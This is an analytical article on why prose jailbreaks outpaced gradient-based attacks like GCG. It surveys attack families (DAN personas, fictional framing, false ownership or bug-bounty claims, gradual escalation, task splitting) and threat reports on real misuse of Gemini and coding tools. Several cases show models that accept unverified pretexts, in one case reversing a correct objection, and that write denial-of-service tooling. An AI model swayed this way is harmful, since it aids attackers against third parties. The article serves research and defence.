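# Why human-written jailbreaks outpaced gradient-based attacks in real-world misuse

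## What counts as a human-written jailbreak and as a gradient-based attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Users began writing jailbreaks in ordinary prose within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They told the chatbot to play a character without rules, claimed permissions they did not have, or worked up to the forbidden question over several messages. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning instead used the model's gradients to search for text that makes it comply. The method that became standard, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG, 2023), produces a mostly unreadable string that is added after the request. Recorded attackers have mostly used prose. Why they did so is a separate question from whether prose is more effective, and both answers depend on which attacks count as human-written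 and which as gradient-based.

### Models, refusals and access

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model gains this ability from training on internet text, along with whatever harmful knowledge the text contained. Developers then train it further in steps described by the US standards institute NIST (2025). They tune the model on examples of ideal answers, have people compare answers, fit a second model to those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to push the first model toward answers that the second one scores highly. This training makes the model tend to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal is also a series of probable tokens, and rewording the request can make other tokens more probable.

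People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish them by whose intent the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, typically by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for the user. The programmer Simon Willison, who recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined "prompt injection", meant the mixing of trusted and untrusted content, and Willison (2024) complained that people were using the term for jailbreaking. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) still defines jailbreaking as a category of prompt injection.

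An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute derivatives of any internal value. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Nasr and colleagues further distinguish between black-box attackers who see the probabilities of the output tokens and those who see only the finished text. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot sees only the text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access.

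The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test requests on which it obtains the forbidden output. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model answers when no jailbreak is used. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried 55 jailbreak prompts on 390 questions from 13 forbidden categories. They counted a success only when the response answered the question, so explaining what a botnet is did not count if the question was how to build one. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the categories included legal opinions and political lobbying. The average jailbreak raised that to 68.5%, and the best one to 99.8%.

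### From pictures to text

Gradient-based jailbreaks descend from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Take a photograph of a cat that an image classifier labels correctly. To the classifier the photograph is a long list of numbers *x*, the brightness values of its pixels. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the classifier's error on the correct label *y*. An attacker with white-box access can compute the derivative of *L* with respect to every number in the list, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would make the error bigger. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the bad direction:

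*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Each change to a pixel value is too small to see. But even a small color photograph holds more than 100,000 of these values, and the changes all push the model's answer in the same direction. Together they can change it from "cat" to "toaster" while a person still sees the same cat.

Text can't be changed in tiny steps the way an image can, because no word lies one percent of the way from "cat" to "dog". Gradient-based attacks on language models therefore compute derivatives with respect to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, then use them to choose real tokens. GCG uses the derivatives to shortlist token swaps in an adversarial suffix and keeps the swap that makes a compliant opening such as "Sure" most likely.

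### What people write by hand

Nobody has settled how many kinds of human-written jailbreak there are. The kinds overlap, and attackers combine them. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) studied people who attack models by hand and identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack an Italian model, collected 1,364 conversations and sorted the techniques into seven families.

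In December 2022, an electrical engineering student with the Reddit name walkerspider posted a persona prompt that told ChatGPT to act as DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character free of OpenAI's rules. The student told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that the prompt had taken about an hour and a half of testing. Other users wrote their own versions, one of which gave DAN a stock of points and threatened the character with death if it started refusing again. The earliest copy that Shen and colleagues collected dates from January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Prompts in this first family averaged 426 tokens. Those in the next family averaged 934 and added claims such as that ChatGPT was now running in a developer mode. The original family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it.

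Fictional framing puts the request into a story, a joke or an imagined scenario without changing the model's identity, so that the dangerous detail becomes something a character knows. Giarrusso and colleagues list a closely related technique alongside it, in which the user presents the request as academic research or a controlled experiment.

Persuasion gives the model reasons to comply or pressures it to do so. Giarrusso and colleagues condense an earlier catalog of forty techniques into six groups, which cover statistics and logic, the names of experts, praise, urgency, threats and plain insistence. One common trick is to claim that the model has already answered the same question.

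In gradual escalation, an attacker starts with a harmless conversation and builds each question on the model's previous answer, so that no message looks bad by itself. Researchers named the best-known version Crescendo. They first carried it out by hand and then, as NIST notes, automated it with a second language model, which matters for the classification below.

Some false claims of authority are about the model, for example that it is in administrator mode or that somebody has already jailbroken it. Others are about the user. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes a man with little evident experience who got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude by claiming to belong to a red team, a group that attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses.

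Finally, an attacker can hide the purpose of a request by splitting the task into parts that each look like routine work. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports criminals doing this across several sessions. This differs from token splitting, which only changes how a request looks. In token splitting, the attacker breaks up a forbidden word with dots or spaces so that a filter does not recognize it.

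### Who searched, and what does the work

The distinction between human-written and gradient-based attacks combines two questions. The first is whether a program searched for the attack or a person did so by trying things out. The second is whether the attack works through what the text means.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, define a semantic jailbreak as one that is fluent, with perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model) in the range of ordinary writing, and contains no compact run of tokens whose removal would neutralize it. The second condition is unreliable because a one-sentence claim of permission can be as short as a GCG suffix, which Nasr and colleagues put at about 20 tokens, and deleting that sentence may well make the model refuse again.

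Paraphrasing is a better test. If an attack still works after someone rewrites it in other words with the same meaning, it works because of its meaning. Human-written prompts tend to pass. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rate of the most effective prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection fell to 47.7%, but changing a tenth of their words brought it back up to 85.7%. GCG strings tend to fail. Pratap and colleagues cite published results in which randomly changing a tenth of the characters can push the success rate below 1%. These are different edits on different models, so the size of the gap isn't meaningful, but it is clear enough that human-written prompts survive changes better.

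Crossing the two questions gives four cells.

| | Works through meaning | Works through the form of the text |
|---|---|---|
| **A person searched** | Human-written jailbreaks: DAN, fictional framing, false permission, slow escalation | Requests in Morse code or base64; forbidden words broken into pieces |
| **A program searched** | A persuasive prompt that another model wrote; a readable prompt found with gradients, if it survives paraphrase | GCG suffixes; gibberish found by random search; the same strings after someone copies them from a forum |

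Human-written jailbreaks fill the top left cell of the table. Gradient-based attacks occupy only part of the bottom row, mostly on the right. Comparing them directly therefore changes both answers at once and leaves out the rest of the table.

Persuasive prompts written by another model are the hardest to classify. In PAIR, a method from 2023, an attacker model drafts a prompt, sees how the target responds, and revises. The result is a semantic jailbreak that no person wrote. Researchers disagree about where it belongs. Pratap and colleagues list PAIR with GCG under token-level attacks, although they describe it as one model persuading another to comply, while *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) uses it as an example of a prompt-level attack. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* calls TAP, a related method that explores a tree of candidate prompts, "optimization-based", while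 *ECHO* (2026) groups it with non-optimization attacks. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) has the clearest scheme. It first separates token-level from prompt-level attacks, then notes that either people or models may write the prompt-level ones. If a judge model scores each draft and the attacker revises to raise the score, PAIR is also an optimization attack, though one that doesn't use gradients.

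A fluent prompt in an attacker's log is good evidence of a semantic jailbreak but weaker evidence of a human-written one. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and one of its successful prompts was a fluent request for help with a spy thriller. Nothing in the text shows that a program produced it. Sometimes there are other clues that a person wrote a prompt, such as the typos and grammatical errors that filled the prompts of Kashif's hacker.

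Gradients can also be used to find readable prompts. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoDAN, which builds a suffix one token at a time and scores each candidate for both jailbreaking and readability. (A second method, also named AutoDAN, evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.) The first is a gradient-based attack even when its output is readable. Whether it is also semantic depends on the paraphrase test, because a readable suffix may still work only because of its exact tokens.

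A random search program can find gibberish jailbreaks by changing a few tokens at random and keeping each change that makes the model more likely to start its reply with "Sure." This method needs output probabilities but no derivatives, so it is an optimization attack, not a gradient-based one, even though Yi and colleagues discuss it under the gradient-based heading.

A string found by gradient search still counts as a gradient-based attack when someone copies it from a forum, just as the DAN prompt still counts as human-written when a script sends it. Copying a string requires no model weights, graphics cards or mathematics, so the difficulty of running GCG cannot by itself explain why such strings are rare in real misuse. One skilled person could run the search and everyone else could copy the result, provided the string works on the model they want to attack.

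### The false owner

Suppose a user falsely tells a coding model that they own a certain server and asks it to find a way in. The model would be right to help if the real owner made the same request. Does the user's lie count as a jailbreak?

Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, studied attackers' prompt logs and reports in *Keep going bro, you've got this* that they contained no sophisticated encoding or extensive evasion. Most of the time, the attackers used a simple "I'm allowed to do this", according to Talos as quoted in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*. Antipov (2026), in *Хакер сказал ИИ*, writes that the attackers said they owned the infrastructure or were doing bug-bounty work, which means hunting for flaws in return for a reward.

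There is a decent case that lying about ownership is not a jailbreak. Like a locksmith who opens a door for a convincing impostor, the model applied its rule to false information. More refusal training would mostly turn away real owners, so the remedy is to check ownership outside the conversation. Fictional framing looks different. Even a real novelist isn't entitled to a working recipe for a nerve agent, so the fictional frame defeats the training itself.

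Falsely claiming to own a server differs from other jailbreaks, but it is still a jailbreak. Safety training should make the model refuse to help someone break into a stranger's server, and the lie gets the request through. NIST defines a jailbreak by the intent to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, which the false owner has and the true owner lacks, even if they type identical words. The lie works purely through its meaning, since any phrasing of "this is mine" will do. It therefore belongs among the semantic jailbreaks, though this means that jailbreaks in the same category need different defenses.

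Counting the lie as a human-written jailbreak makes such jailbreaks look more common in records of misuse. Excluding it reduces the number of jailbreaks in the Talos logs but doesn't increase the number of optimized strings.

A lie counts as a jailbreak only if it changes the model's response. If the model would have helped anyone who asked, there was no refusal to get past. Antipov writes that in a number of cases the model went along after such an explanation, which suggests that the explanation mattered, but confirming this would require testing the same request without the lie.

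## What adversarial machine learning researchers expected attackers to do

The scarcity of gradient-based jailbreaks in real misuse is surprising only if somebody expected them to be common. The people with the most reason to expect this worked in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies how attackers make trained models fail. Reconstructed, their reasoning would go like this:

1. Against image classifiers, a cheap algorithm finds better attacks than any person can.
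2. Language models are neural networks too, so they have the same kind of weakness.
3. So the jailbreaks to fear are the ones that a program computes.

A researcher who feared computed jailbreaks might have believed that they were possible, that they were the jailbreaks a defense was most likely to fail against, or that criminals would use them. The second claim is stronger than the first, but a researcher can hold either without the third. Most of the confusion about what the field predicted comes from treating the three claims as one.

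### From image classifiers to chatbots

Gradient-based attacks on images broke defenses far more effectively than any person could, at least under the rules that adversarial machine learning researchers set for themselves. This was an exception in computer security. According to Nasr and colleagues, people find the best attacks in most of computer security. They use automated tools but rely mainly on ingenuity, unless the attack is a simple search, such as guessing passwords. In adversarial machine learning, a researcher attacked a new defense by writing some code and running it. The standard algorithm, projected gradient descent, repeats a small gradient step many times while keeping the total change to the image within a limit.

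According to Nasr and colleagues, when researchers turned to language models, they treated jailbreaks like a vision problem and built automated attacks to repeat the earlier success. These attacks were slow, expensive and hard to tune, and expert humans routinely beat them. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, two of the lead authors, had also helped write the two best-known 2023 papers on computed attacks against chatbots, so they are partly criticizing their own work. They know the field well, but they wrote this account two years later, when they already knew the outcome. Because it covers only the tools researchers built, it doesn't show that anyone expected criminals to use them.

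The third step of this reasoning doesn't follow from the second. Even if language models share the weakness of image classifiers, a program still has to find an input that exploits it, which is harder when the input is made of whole words. People can also attack a chatbot more easily than an image classifier, because anyone who can write can argue with a chatbot, while nobody can work out by hand how to adjust 100,000 pixel values.

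### Two papers from the summer of 2023

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether safety-trained models stay safe when an attacker picks the worst possible input. They tested two existing optimization attacks, ARCA and GBDA, using each to choose 30 tokens of a conversation to try to make chatbots produce particular toxic phrases. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA about 1%.

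The attacks on Vicuna could have failed because the model was robust or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They used brute force on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to find inputs that made it produce a very unlikely next word. Then they tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find any input with the same effect. Every test case had a solution, so a good enough attack would have scored 100%. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA still solved only 30.6%. The failures against Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that it was safe.

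The same researchers got a very different result with images. They attacked three open-source chatbots that accept images, using gradients to adjust the pixels, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text attack "may be able to induce harmful output" too, but wrote that they could not prove it.

This is a claim about what is possible. Carlini and colleagues say they are mostly "not concerned with any particular practical adversary" and use adversarial examples to measure worst-case behavior. One motive they mention is the view of some alignment researchers that an advanced model could threaten humanity's survival. If that is right, a single successful attack could be devastating, so it matters whether a bad input exists even if almost nobody would look for it. They add that their attacks would probably be practical for malicious users, which is a slightly stronger claim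 but still about what attackers could do.

Their introduction also hints at why the field turned to optimization. They acknowledge that people had already "social engineered" chatbots into harmful answers, but say this was difficult to study scientifically. "Fortunately", they continue, the field had a decade of experience with adversarial examples. Computed attacks are much easier to study than conversations with a chatbot because they have a score, a budget and a repeatable procedure. It would be natural for researchers to study what they could measure, whether or not they expected attackers to use the same methods.

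A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) confirmed the conjecture in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Some of the suffixes that their method, GCG, found on open models also worked on commercial chatbots. They also suspected that automated attacks were "faster and more effective than manual engineering" and might leave many existing safety methods insufficient.

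The paper by Zou and colleagues offers limited evidence on how GCG compares with human-written jailbreaks. They measured GCG against three earlier optimization methods. When they tried its suffixes on other models, their baselines were the bare request and the request with an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", which is about the simplest human-written jailbreak there is. These baselines did not include DAN or its elaborate descendants, which had been circulating for half a year.

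The most successful attacks in the paper that made GCG famous, however, were partly written by hand. When GCG's suffixes failed against GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each prompt. Nearly all of the prompts then worked, often after a change as small as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. Against Claude 2, which resisted the suffixes well, the researchers got an answer by first playing a word game with the model. They conceded that this could be called a return to manual engineering, but replied that a program could probably learn to do it too.

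Zou and colleagues wrote that people tricking models by hand was "ultimately the primary mode for attacking such models", and that it made sense for developers to train against it. In their ethics section, they judged that releasing GCG would add little harm for the time being because hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread. They expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own. They also thought that any dedicated team set on producing harmful content would eventually discover similar techniques, though this does not imply that such a team would prefer GCG to a jailbreak copied from Reddit.

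Zou and colleagues worried that attacks would keep succeeding, largely because of the history of computer vision. After ten years of research, attacks on image classifiers still worked, developers almost never deployed the best defenses, and every filter meant to detect attacks had failed. But they also reported that newer chatbots resisted their suffixes better than older ones, which they said counted somewhat against their prediction. They suspected this trend was misleading because they had computed the suffixes on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled the older model.

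### Researchers who expected something simpler

Some adversarial machine learning researchers had argued years earlier that real attackers would ignore the field's methods. One was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped invent the one-step gradient attack on images and co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018). Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers proposing defenses for image classifiers assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only very slightly. Many of these papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service where attackers would need their changes to be undetectable and found no compelling example.

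Adversarial machine learning researchers' best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss it could knock it over instead of computing a subtle pattern of stickers, which takes expertise and may fail in poor light or from another angle. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid detection, and viewers will tolerate this because they want the stream to stay up. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

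Gilmer and colleagues also tested large changes against the best available defense for a standard collection of handwritten digits, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break under the usual rules. They drew a line at a random angle across each image, leaving the digit easy to read. Without any knowledge of the model, they needed a median of six tries to cause an error. This weakens the argument's starting premise about images, because an attacker who is free to make large changes may not need an algorithm, even though algorithms beat people at finding tiny ones.

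Jailbreakers can change a prompt however they like, and researchers knew this in 2023. Carlini and colleagues noted that a malicious user has no need for stealth, and Zou and colleagues welcomed being able to make any change to the prompt. Both groups had dropped the rule that Gilmer and colleagues objected to most in 2018, that changes to an input must be too small to notice, but they still used an optimizer to find attacks. Researchers paid much less attention to the other question from 2018, whether a motivated attacker would choose optimization over a method that needs no machine learning.

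In slides for a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini raised a similar question, "Do we have real attacks yet?", and checked examples for a new idea, a real system and a realistic threat model. Several failed at least one test, while an attack on ad blocking passed all three. Carlini advised colleagues to attack real systems.

In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Hyrum Anderson (2021), then at Microsoft, counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. Hardly anyone had put the work to use over that period. Almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. When Microsoft's red team attacked systems that relied on machine learning, it found that ordinary measures such as access control and permissions still protected them most. This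 is only indirect evidence about attackers, but those who can get in through careless permissions have little reason to learn about gradients.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made the fullest case for the claim in its title. It appeared in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, and four of its six authors worked in industry. In slides about the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) trace it to a research seminar in July 2022, where attendees from companies kept saying that "real attackers guess". The paper is about classifiers that catch spam and phishing, so it is evidence about the habits of people who attack machine learning for money rather than about jailbreaks.

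To see what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues studied the logs of a commercial detector that uses screenshots to identify phishing web pages. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers examined 4,600 of them by eye, stopping once they had 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples, and then studied what had made each of the 100 hard to classify. The attackers had used the kinds of tricks phishers have used for decades. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and left the name out on 16.

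This evidence has a gap because the researchers looked only at pages that left the detector unsure. A strong gradient-based attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how its maker designed it. In their slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer that they cannot yet prove the claim in the paper's title.

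Their account of Facebook's spam defenses explains why guessing might still be the sensible choice. A spammer's post has to pass checks for automated behavior, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity before it reaches the kind of content classifier that researchers attack. A program that sends thousands of test posts is likely to fail the first check. A spammer usually can't tell which check blocked a post, so there is no clear score to optimize.

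They also reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defenses against those attacks. Of those 88, 63% tested on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals were already active. One in five included experiments on a real system. More than a quarter never mentioned cost, and only three gave a figure in dollars.

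Researchers usually measure an attack's effort by counting queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning pair used the fewest queries, 320, but took the longest, 42 days, some of which they spent waiting to see how their rivals did. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. Another team made 9,982 queries, mostly by automation and probably with little effort.

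Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the gradient optimization "is not the expensive part". Berlin thought the main cost was building a tool that could generate many different attacks without a shared pattern that would give them away. He also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got through.

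*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the 2022 paper for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) only partly addresses this objection. It considers an attacker who runs a search like GCG but picks the changes at random. This attacker doesn't need gradients but still runs an optimizer, whereas the phishers in the logs were blurring logos.

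### Who made the prediction

The plainest forecast about criminals came from outside the research field. In 2020 the market-research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples, a much broader category than gradient-based attacks. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The database does not cover all cyberattacks, so it cannot establish the true share, but nothing in it suggests a figure near 30%.

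Carlini and colleagues said that computed jailbreaks of text models were probably possible, and they were proved right within a month. Zou and colleagues suspected that such attacks were also stronger than anything people wrote by hand, but did not test this properly. Neither group predicted that criminals would switch to computed attacks. Still, much of the field chose its problems and tools as if the attacks that mattered would be computed, and seldom asked who would bother to compute them. The researchers who did ask, in 2018 and again in 2022, expected attackers to take the easiest route that worked, but they were thinking of stop signs and phishing pages, not chatbots.

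## What attackers have been recorded doing

People trying to get past chatbots' refusals have posted prompts on Reddit, typed them into accounts that developers could inspect, and accidentally left chat logs exposed online. Most of what they wrote was plain language. But each of these records comes from a particular group, and none covers misuse as a whole.

### A year of shared prompts

The main early record is Shen and colleagues' collection of 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They took the prompts from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had tagged them that way. As a check, three people independently labeled 400 of the prompts and almost always agreed with each other.

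Most of the people sharing jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared any, 632 shared only one. But 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each. The most active, a Discord user, refined and shared 36 over 250 days, moving quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To trace how the prompts spread, Shen and colleagues sorted them into 131 groups, which they call "communities", based on how many characters would have to change to turn one prompt into another. Nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, each of these small groups came from two accounts, appeared in two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups, including DAN and its close variants, averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

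Shen and colleagues suggest that prompts spread because they work. Users share and adapt effective prompts, while those that don't catch on soon disappear. Their tests support this only weakly. On GPT-3.5, a random sample of prompts from the small groups succeeded 64.4% of the time, only slightly below the 68.5% average for the large groups. Sixteen of the 129 prompts in that sample worked more than 95% of the time, yet hardly anyone had shared them. Luck and where someone posted a prompt probably mattered too.

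A new jailbreak usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-sharing websites about 23 days later. From September 2023, the websites were the main source, supplying roughly three-quarters or more of the jailbreaks, as users began to package prompts with models and release them as a kind of service. One group of prompts spread more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because users had asked each other not to post them where OpenAI might notice. A collection like this one tends to miss the prompts that people guarded most carefully.

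Five of the best prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. Most of the well-known prompts stopped working with the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The average success rate for the large groups of prompts had barely changed between the March and June versions, but fell from 67.1% to 10.3% with the November one. That version refused even to add one and one when the question came with one of the failed prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had found a way to recognize the prompts. Rewording them still got around this, typically in fewer than ten automatic attempts.

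None of this evidence can show whether attackers preferred human-written jailbreaks to optimized ones. Shen and colleagues looked in places where people share readable prompts, and GCG wasn't released until July 2023, more than halfway through their study period. They chose shared prompts partly because anyone can use them without further optimization, and they left the comparison with optimized prompts to future work.

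A shared jailbreak is not evidence of a crime either. Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning and found that most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts for role-playing games. One jailbreak made ChatGPT refuse to write campaign emails that it would normally have written. Judging by its reply, "My sole purpose is satisfying men's desires, not writing email campaigns," the prompt's writer was probably not planning a cyberattack.

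### What Google saw on Gemini

Threat reports from AI companies give a closer view of real misuse. Google's Threat Intelligence Group tracks criminals and government-backed hackers and can examine what they ask Gemini, Google's model. In January 2025 the group reported that attackers had tried only basic measures or publicly available jailbreak prompts, and that these had failed.

By the end of 2025, some attackers had found cover stories that worked. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published that November, describes a hacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in an already compromised system. Gemini responded that a detailed answer would be unsafe. The hacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which security enthusiasts attack practice systems, and Gemini gave useful help. After that, the hacker opened many requests with the same story,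 including some about phishing and exploiting particular software.

This case is unusually good evidence that a pretext got a request past a refusal, because the same person made much the same request with and without the lie. Most accounts of real misuse include only the attempt that succeeded. The case is still not a controlled experiment, since a model's answers vary between attempts and the hacker may have changed more than the story.

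An Iranian state-sponsored group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros also ran into refusals. Its members told Gemini they were students finishing a university project, or that they were writing a paper on cybersecurity. They then asked for help with a script that contained the address of their control server and its encryption key, and these details helped Google disrupt the campaign.

Later pretexts sounded more professional. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the Chinese group APT31 told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert and claimed to be testing a security tool while asking about specific US targets. The May edition reports that another group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and made up a scenario about checking router software for flaws.

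Google calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking", but it isn't clear that the personas got past any refusal. People with legitimate questions also tell models to act as experts in the hope of better answers, so APT31 and UNC2814 may have wanted Gemini to be more competent, more compliant, or both. Google also observed UNC795, another group based in China, using Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, but Gemini refused when the group tried to build tools that broke Google's rules.

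Some attackers send jailbreaks automatically. PROMPTSPY, Android malware that Google analyzed, uses a fixed prompt to request Gemini's help in operating the victim's phone. The prompt gives Gemini a harmless persona to get past its safety filters. The malware sends this prompt repeatedly, but the text is still readable role-play.

A much larger operation tried to extract Gemini's reasoning, which Google normally summarizes before showing it to users. The attackers apparently wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts, and the instruction it quotes from them tells Gemini to think in the user's language. The attackers wanted hidden text rather than harmful content, so this was not a jailbreak in the usual sense. But people trying to clone a model are more likely than most criminals to know how to run an optimizer, and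 the instruction Google quotes is still an ordinary sentence.

### Two conversations from attackers' machines

A developer monitoring its own service sees only the attackers it catches. Cisco Talos instead studied the prompt histories that AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save on the user's machine. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Claims of ownership and permission made up most of the jailbreaks in the logs, and the files show how these claims played out over whole conversations.

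One operator wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. The operator claimed to need it to test protection they had built for a home network. After some discussion of the target, the model wrote the software. The operator seemed to understand little of it and soon returned to complain that bots were not connecting properly.

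The bots turned out to be Android televisions, and the operator already seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. As these details came out, the model objected more and more strongly. The operator kept insisting that the televisions were virtual machines and that the traffic was only simulated. The model kept objecting, but it had already provided the basic tool.

The pretext was plausible, and worked, until the operator revealed too much. The operator couldn't program, so they could not repair their attack software without persuading the model to help again. Talos treats the case as a failure of the safeguards, and it was, although the refusals were probably a real nuisance to this operator.

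The second operator was more experienced, and had tens of millions of email addresses and wanted to know which ones still worked. The operator called this list "scrubbing", but did it by sending real messages to the addresses and seeing which ones arrived. The operator presented each message as a privacy-policy update from a website named Tubely.

When the operator asked whether this was legal, the model answered that a company may clean up a list of its own subscribers, but that these addresses included customers of an unrelated business who had never signed up for Tubely. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator argued about the law, and the model partly conceded but still objected to sending "account updates" to people without accounts.

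The operator then claimed to have had about 50 million people on Tubely. The model accepted this without checking it and reversed its assessment, concluding that the recipients were Tubely users after all and that "the ethical question evaporates". It also suggested that some internal team had picked the other companies' names on the datasets as labels. The operator had never said this, and had elsewhere described the data as coming from separate outside audiences. Talos traced the Tubely domain to a site that, between 2009 and 2011, asked new members for their email passwords and then sent invitations to everyone in their address books.

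The mailer's decisive message was a short factual claim that doesn't look like an attack. Filters that search for strange text or role-play would have missed it. The model had correctly identified the problem, but its later reasoning dismissed it.

Talos concludes that when safeguards did engage, they "accomplished little", but in some of its other cases they did more. Models repeatedly asked novices who claimed to be hunting for bugs to prove that they had permission, and in one conversation a model offered to confirm certain flaws but refused to change anything on the target's systems. Sometimes repeating the words "bug bounty" was enough to get the model to resume helping. Some users were telling the truth. One researcher gave the model a list of permitted targets and prize amounts from a real bug-bounty program, and it cooperated readily. Talos often couldn't tell the honest testers from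 the liars, which suggests how hard the same judgment is for a model in the middle of a conversation.

### Switching models and buying access

An attacker who is refused by one model can switch to another. A Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos files built an AI agent with the persona of a criminal hacker and aimed it at small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused. After spending a lot of time trying to get it to comply, the operator switched to an uncensored model, one without the usual refusals, which did the work without a jailbreak. In at least one case the agent copied an app's database, with records on more than 1,300 users.

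Other attackers pay someone else to deal with refusals. Google's November 2025 report describes a maturing underground market for AI tools on English- and Russian-language forums. Sellers market the tools much like ordinary software, with free versions that carry ads and subscriptions that unlock more features. The sellers of almost every notable tool promised help with phishing.

Some of these products secretly run on jailbroken commercial models. Google reports that Xanthorox does this, although its sellers claim it is an independent model. One jailbreak can therefore serve many customers who never see it. If criminals use optimized strings anywhere, services like this are a likely place, because a supplier could add the string to every request without telling the buyers.

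Other suppliers sell only access. By May 2026, Google was tracking services that registered accounts automatically and abused free trials to give attackers anonymous use of premium models. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that attackers were also stealing access to paid AI services. According to Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), underground markets now trade in stolen credentials for language models, and some victims have received fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. A stolen account doesn't remove a model's refusals, but the attacker loses little when the developer bans the account, so clumsy attempts carry less risk.

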